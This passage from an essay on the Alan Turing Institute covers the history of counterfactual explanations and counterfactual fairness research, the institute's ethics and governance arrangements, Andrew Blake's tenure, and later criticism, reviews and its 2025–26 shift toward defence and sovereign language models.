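Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant with an income of £32,000 and debts of £6,000 scores 32 − 12 = 20. She could have gained the other ten points with £10,000 more income or £5,000 less debt. If the median absolute deviation is £8,000 for income and £2,500 for debt, the distances are 10 / 8 = 1.25 and 5 / 2.5 = 2. The income change is the shorter distance, so the explanation is "if your income had been £42,000, you would have got the loan". When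 λ is 0.1, the search stops at a rise of £9,375, which is too small to get the loan. At λ = 10 it reaches £9,994, and it gets closer to £10,000 as λ increases.

If the lender had measured distance in plain pounds, the smallest change would have been the £5,000 of debt. Both explanations are true, and the applicant would probably find the one about debt more useful. Whoever chooses the distance measure therefore has some control over which explanation people receive, and a lender could choose a measure that draws attention away from an awkward input.

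The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, admission test score and earlier marks. For one black student, the explanation was that the prediction would have been different if the student had scored higher on the test and been white. The student could not change race, but the explanation showed that the model was using it.

Solon Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan set out the main objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), which is that a change to an input does not necessarily correspond to something a person can do. The applicant might have to change jobs to earn £42,000, and if the lender also rewards time in the same job, her score could fall. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she applies again. In 2021, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf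 and Isabel Valera addressed the problem of linked inputs by searching for actions and using a causal model to work out their effects on other inputs. This gives better advice when the causal model is right, but someone has to supply that model.

Even so, the basic idea has entered the law. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the court suggested that a company might explain a credit score by showing how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

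### Fairness to the same person in another group

Russell also worked on a second use of counterfactuals, with Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and Ricardo Silva. All but Loftus, who was at New York University, had posts at the institute as well as at a British university. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), they called a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, for example another race or sex. Formally, for every outcome y and every alternative group a′,

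P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected characteristic, X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the prediction. The left side describes the person as she is. On the right, A changes to a′ and everything A influences changes accordingly, while the background causes that don't depend on A stay the same.

In one of their examples, about car insurance, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of one ethnic group also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A driver's taste for red is A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness, which alone determines the cost of claims. If a driver from the group and a driver from outside it both have U = 2, they will cost the insurer the same, but their tastes for red are 3 and 2. An insurer that ignores ethnicity and sets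 prices by taste for red overcharges the driver from the group. An insurer that subtracts A gets 2 for both. Leaving out the protected characteristic can therefore make a prediction less fair, because the insurer needs it to correct for its effect on taste for red.

The correction reduces accuracy. On data from 21,790 law students, the typical error in predicting first-year grades rose from about 0.87 for a model that used all the variables, including race and sex, to between 0.92 and 0.93 for two counterfactually fair models.

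The definition depends on a causal model, and analysts usually cannot tell from data alone which model is right. If taste for red in one group came from something that did cause accidents, subtracting A would be a mistake. Two careful analysts could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same insurer. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, made a deeper objection in 2019. She argued that race is partly made up of how society treats a person, so nobody can change it while leaving the rest of that person's life as it was.

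Researchers have not settled these arguments. In 2023 Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is essentially the same as demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that predictions be spread equally across groups. Silva published a rebuttal the next year. Jake Robertson and colleagues took a more practical approach in *FairPFN* (2025), training a neural network on artificial data with known causes so that users need not supply a causal model. The method still relies on assumptions, which are now built into the artificial data.

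### Ethics beside the laboratory

The institute arguably took on ethics without a clear purpose. Its early mission did not mention ethics. MPs then asked for a council and a commission with national duties. Ministers encouraged the institute but gave it neither, and it ended up with six academics who were to lead research, advise colleagues and support public debate. Such a group, with no specific question to answer and no accountability to anyone outside the institute, could easily produce general principles that had no practical effect.

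The collaboration with Russell is the best argument for having ethics at the institute. Wachter and Mittelstadt knew what the law left open, and Russell could turn "the smallest change" into something a computer could calculate. Wachter and Mittelstadt were already colleagues in Oxford, but Russell was at Surrey, and the institute was the affiliation all three shared. This is some evidence that the institute brought together people who might not otherwise have worked together, although one successful paper is not enough to show that a permanent ethics panel was needed. The universities also deserve much of the credit. When MPs held a hearing on algorithms in November 2017, the witness list in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017) listed Adrian Weller as a Turing Fellow, but Wachter only as a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.

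Other bodies took over the national tasks. In the budget of 22 November 2017 the government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), with £9 million to review the rules on data and AI and advise ministers on them. This was close to what MPs had wanted from the commission. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) partly credited the academies' review, which had called for better stewardship of data. The government had to respond publicly to the CDEI's recommendations, but not to the Data Ethics Group's. In 2018 MPs asked the CDEI to evaluate tools for detecting bias and to examine how good an explanation must be for a reasonable person to challenge a decision, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*.

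The institute kept a link with the new centre through Floridi and Weller, who both joined the centre's board, as the Royal Statistical Society's *Two data ethics bodies announce board members and remit* reported. Ministers had promised to put the centre on a statutory footing, but never did. They closed its advisory board in 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, by which time it was part of a government department.

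The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up with £5 million in 2018, took on independent research and public deliberation. Its founding partners included the Turing, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Statistical Society. It describes its task as studying and debating how data and AI affect people, including the ethical questions and who gains or loses. Hetan Shah, the statistical society's executive director, traced the Ada Lovelace Institute's roots to the society's 2015 call for a Council for Data Ethics, so the original proposal did lead to an independent body, though it was outside the Turing and had no official role.

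The institute's larger effort to advise government, the Public Policy Programme, began in May 2018, two months after Blake left.

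## Blake's change of role, his departure and later verdicts on the institute's design

Blake was the institute's sole head for about a year at most. On 21 October 2016, Sir Alan Wilson signed a letter to MPs as chief executive, offering to lead a commission on AI. By July 2017, Blake was research director. Listing Blake as "director, 2015–2018" hides this change and gives him credit and blame for about a year and a half when someone else was chief executive.

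### From director to research director

Wilson, a mathematician known for his models of cities, had led the University of Leeds for 13 years. The exact date of the change, the reason for it and the formal division of duties are unclear. The titles suggest that Wilson took over running the organisation while Blake kept charge of the science. Their public work fits this, since Wilson dealt with Parliament and Blake lectured on machine learning. Blake may have wanted less administration, or the board may have wanted someone with more experience of running a large public body.

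The arrangement did not continue after they left. In a notice about the succession in 2018, the University of Oslo called Wilson the "interim chief executive". His successor, Sir Adrian Smith, held both titles and appears as "Institute Director and CEO" in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024).

### A wider remit and a new director

The institute added artificial intelligence to its remit in 2017 because of a government recommendation, according to its profile in The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. The recommendation came from a review of the AI industry that Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti wrote for ministers and published that October. The change made little difference to Blake's own subject, since he had worked on AI since his doctorate, but it made the institute responsible for a field that its founders had not designed it to cover. In February 2018 Adrian Weller,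 a Cambridge machine learning researcher who had given evidence to MPs on algorithms, became the institute's programme director for AI.

Blake left a month later, about two and a half years into a planned five-year appointment. According to his profile at DataSig, a mathematics research programme, he stepped down to concentrate on his research, "in particular autonomous vehicles". This is plausible, because self-driving cars had been the main example in his talk in Germany the previous summer. Within months he was leading Samsung's new AI laboratory in Cambridge.

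Eight more universities joined the institute in 2018: Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary, Birmingham, Exeter, Bristol and Southampton. The first three are in the north of England, where none of the original members was based. The new universities paid to take part, but the five founding universities and EPSRC remained the owners.

Smith, a statistician and the vice-chancellor of the University of London, arrived that autumn. He had been a senior official in the business department. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society said the appointment would keep statistics central to the institute, according to the society's *Former RSS president appointed director of Alan Turing Institute*. On 3 September, shortly before Wilson stepped down at the Turing, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) announced his move there.

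### Owners who received the money

Criticism of the institute grew sharply in 2023. That June, former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague called for a new national laboratory to replace it, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023). A panel led by Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, was then conducting the institute's five-year review, which EPSRC published as *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). The most detailed attack is an essay from Alec Muffett's blog, *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), based on interviews with insiders, research funders, academics and civil servants, most of them anonymous.

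The essay's main charge is that the founding universities had a conflict of interest. They governed the institute, supplied its researchers and received its grants, which made them "customers and suppliers", in the words of a former insider. Each university appointed a liaison director, whose real job, according to the essay, was to win as much research money as possible for that university.

According to the essay, the five founding universities paid in £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million in grants, or £1.96 for every pound. The newer universities paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million, or under 50p for every pound.

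These figures show who did well, but the essay's word "profit" is misleading, because a university has to spend a grant on research. According to the essay, British research councils typically pay about 80 per cent of a project's full cost. If the institute's grants worked the same way, £9.8 million would have supported work costing £12.25 million, and the founders would have had to find the other £2.45 million themselves. The choice of year also matters, because 2019 was only the newcomers' first full year, and the essay says the founders too received less than they paid in at first. It would be fairer to compare the two groups at the same stage of membership.

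The conflict of interest existed regardless of the sums involved. EPSRC's panel found that the founding agreement drew the board into operational decisions and gave each member a veto, which sometimes made decisions slow and difficult. The arrangement was even harder to defend by 2023, when the founding universities no longer provided core funding. The panel advised against using the model again without understanding the consequences. This was partly a criticism of EPSRC's own work, since EPSRC had helped create the model as well as commissioning the review.

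The agreement predated Blake, and a veto for every trustee would have made changing it very hard for a director. But this does not fully clear him of the charge. The essay claims that the founders were already making a good return in 2017, when he was research director, and it is not known how much say he had over who received grants. The panel attributed some of the institute's early problems to its design and to "operational methods" in its first phase. That phase included both Blake's time and Wilson's, but the panel blamed nobody by name.

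The institute accepted the criticism of its governance. Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith as chief executive, replied that it had already "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitution, in documents that date from February 2024. Two months later EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million over five years, its first multi-year core funding since 2015.

### Fellows with another employer

Turing Fellows stayed on their universities' payrolls and often spent at most a couple of days a week at the institute. In the Muffett essay, a former member of staff compared them to "a set of sole traders" with little reason to work together. Some contributed a lot, but others treated the institute as "a fancy coffee room".

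Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist involved with the institute since July 2014, made a similar criticism. In the slides for his 2025 talk *Ten Years of Turing*, he called the initial set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. The founding universities were competitors, and the institute had too little money to change how they behaved. Most of them kept some of their strengths out of the partnership, as Cambridge did with health. He would have let every university in from the start, given the institute its own building and computers, and funded it for the long term, as Germany does with its Max Planck institutes.

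The founding agreement made part-time researchers likely, because it left the universities to supply the staff. But the first call for fellows went out in the autumn Blake arrived, and the institute recruited most of its early researchers while he was there. He seems to have had little choice, since few professors would have given up a permanent chair for an institute with five years of funding.

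The arrangement also had advantages. Industrial and foreign partners told the review panel that the institute was a "one-stop shop" through which they could reach academics at several universities. The panel particularly valued the institute's Research Engineering Group, whose full-time programmers and data scientists help turn research into working software. Crowcroft traces the idea for the group to meetings before the institute opened, when people realised that about 90 per cent of the effort in data science went into preparing the data.

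Overall, the panel found "clear value" in the institute's work. One of its examples was Project Bluebird, which is working with Britain's air traffic service to develop an AI system that can control a section of airspace. Another was a health data laboratory, run with the Royal Statistical Society, that answered the government's questions about Covid-19. But a former government insider told the essay's author that the institute had taken 18 months to complete a Covid-related analysis the insider had asked for. The insider thought a competent team could have finished it in one month. Both accounts may be true, since they concern different pieces of work, and the panel also heard that some departments could not get answers quickly enough.

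The panel was less sure that all this work needed a national institute. Some researchers told it that the institute duplicated universities' work and competed with them for grants. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from after 2018, so it is more useful for judging the institute's design than for judging Blake.

### Work for companies

The institute began partnering with companies in 2016. According to the Muffett essay, it later forecast demand for flights with British Airways, looked for telecoms fraud with Accenture and improved recommendations of Android games for Samsung. The essay does not dispute the quality of this work but questions why a national institute was doing it. Companies could have hired academics or consultants, and the institute's public funding allowed it to charge less than its commercial rivals.

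This charge concerns Blake's time more directly than the others. He welcomed the institute's links with industry when he was appointed, and he spoke for the institute when Intel joined. But the founders had already planned on those links, and the opening budget was tight, so the decision to seek commercial money predated him. Projects were chosen both during his time and after it.

Work on finding fraud in telephone networks is easier to defend than work on recommending games, because its methods are more likely to be useful well beyond one company. The institute needed a rule for telling such projects apart. In 2023 the review panel still found no strategic approach to choosing partners, though it thought the institute set sensible limits on their number. The early research programmes show no sign of such an approach under Blake either.

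### Missing language models

The most damaging charge is that the national institute for AI missed the most important development in its field, language models. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". The Muffett essay claims that the institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous.

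That claim is too strong. In 2021 Kasra Hosseini and colleagues at the institute published language models trained on nineteenth-century English books, including a version of Google's BERT. But these were tools for historians, so they only slightly weaken the wider criticism. National newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, when the company at first declined to release it, yet the institute's 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*, mentioned large language models once in 66 pages.

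The institute's senior researchers replied that the models had surprised the whole world. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing", said Michael Wooldridge, then its director of foundational AI research. Few people predicted how good these models would become, but a national institute should have been following them closely by 2019. Smith pointed to the briefings, training and roundtables the institute had provided for officials. This fairly answered the criticism that it was doing nothing in 2023, but did not explain its record before then.

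Most of those years came after Blake left. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, in June 2017, when Blake was research director. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, three months after he left. The essay blames an outlook common among senior British computer scientists, who were strongest in older approaches such as probabilistic modelling and doubted that neural networks would achieve much. Blake later admitted that he had shared this outlook. It may have affected which researchers and projects the institute supported, but there is no direct evidence that he turned down work on language models.

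The nearest thing to such evidence is one line in Crowcroft's slides from December 2025, where he wrote that Edinburgh had been "denied chance to do first LLM a decade ago" because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of web text, which would have fitted on one or two ordinary hard drives. If the date is right, the refusal came around the time Blake started, but Crowcroft did not name the person or body responsible. Britain lost an early start in training such models, though a model from that time would have predated the transformer and would probably have been far weaker than GPT-2.

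### The turn to defence

Many of the institute's critics made an exception for its defence and security work, which has its own team and research agenda. The Muffett essay quotes a security researcher at Google DeepMind who called the centre for emerging technology and security "the best bit of Turing". The agreement with GCHQ predated Blake, but it grew into the wider defence partnership during his time at the institute. Anyone who holds him partly responsible for what went wrong in the early programmes should also give him some of the credit for the defence work.

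In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute demanding that it make defence and security the core of its work. He suggested new leadership and made further government investment depend on the change, according to a BBC report reposted as Slashdot's *UK Minister Tells Turing AI Institute To Focus On Defense*. The same month, the think tank Centre for British Progress wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

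The institute was already cutting back. It reviewed more than 100 projects in 2024–25 and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Innes wrote there that the crucial lesson of its first ten years was "we must focus", in effect conceding one of the critics' main points, that the institute had tried to do too much. Staff whose projects were at risk resisted the cuts, and some complained to the Charity Commission of a "toxic internal culture". Innes resigned on 27 August.

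Writing in UnHerd (2025) before Innes resigned, Alex Chalmers doubted that Kyle would succeed, because ministers did not choose the institute's chair or chief executive and had no say in its strategy. This independence was also part of the founding design. Chalmers was right about ministers' formal powers, but the institute depended on public money, and its funder soon wanted much the same thing as Kyle.

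UKRI, which oversees EPSRC, released the results of a midterm review of the institute on 2 April 2026 (UKTN, 2026). The institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers recognised its scientific excellence but recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice, and UKRI asked for a plan by September.

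George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spies, became the institute's chief executive in 2026. That October he confirmed that national resilience would be the institute's main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He argued that Britain needed some AI that no foreign government or company could switch off. The United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. Williamson accepted that the institute could not match the big laboratories' budgets, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models.

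The institute has some experience of building language models. In spring 2025 its researchers spent six weeks building one with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, that answered health questions about as well as the best large models of the time. On 23 October 2026 the institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. So language models are now part of its plans, though it is starting years behind the leading laboratories.

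The narrower mission put projects at risk in 2025, including work on online safety and health inequality. That December, Crowcroft asked why the institute should limit itself to four challenges when finance and other fields still wanted its help. He also called autonomous weapons unethical and thought government pressure was undermining the independence of research.

By the end of November, a more favourable midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). This falls short of finding value for money satisfactory, and any improvement since April is the work of people who took charge long after Blake left.
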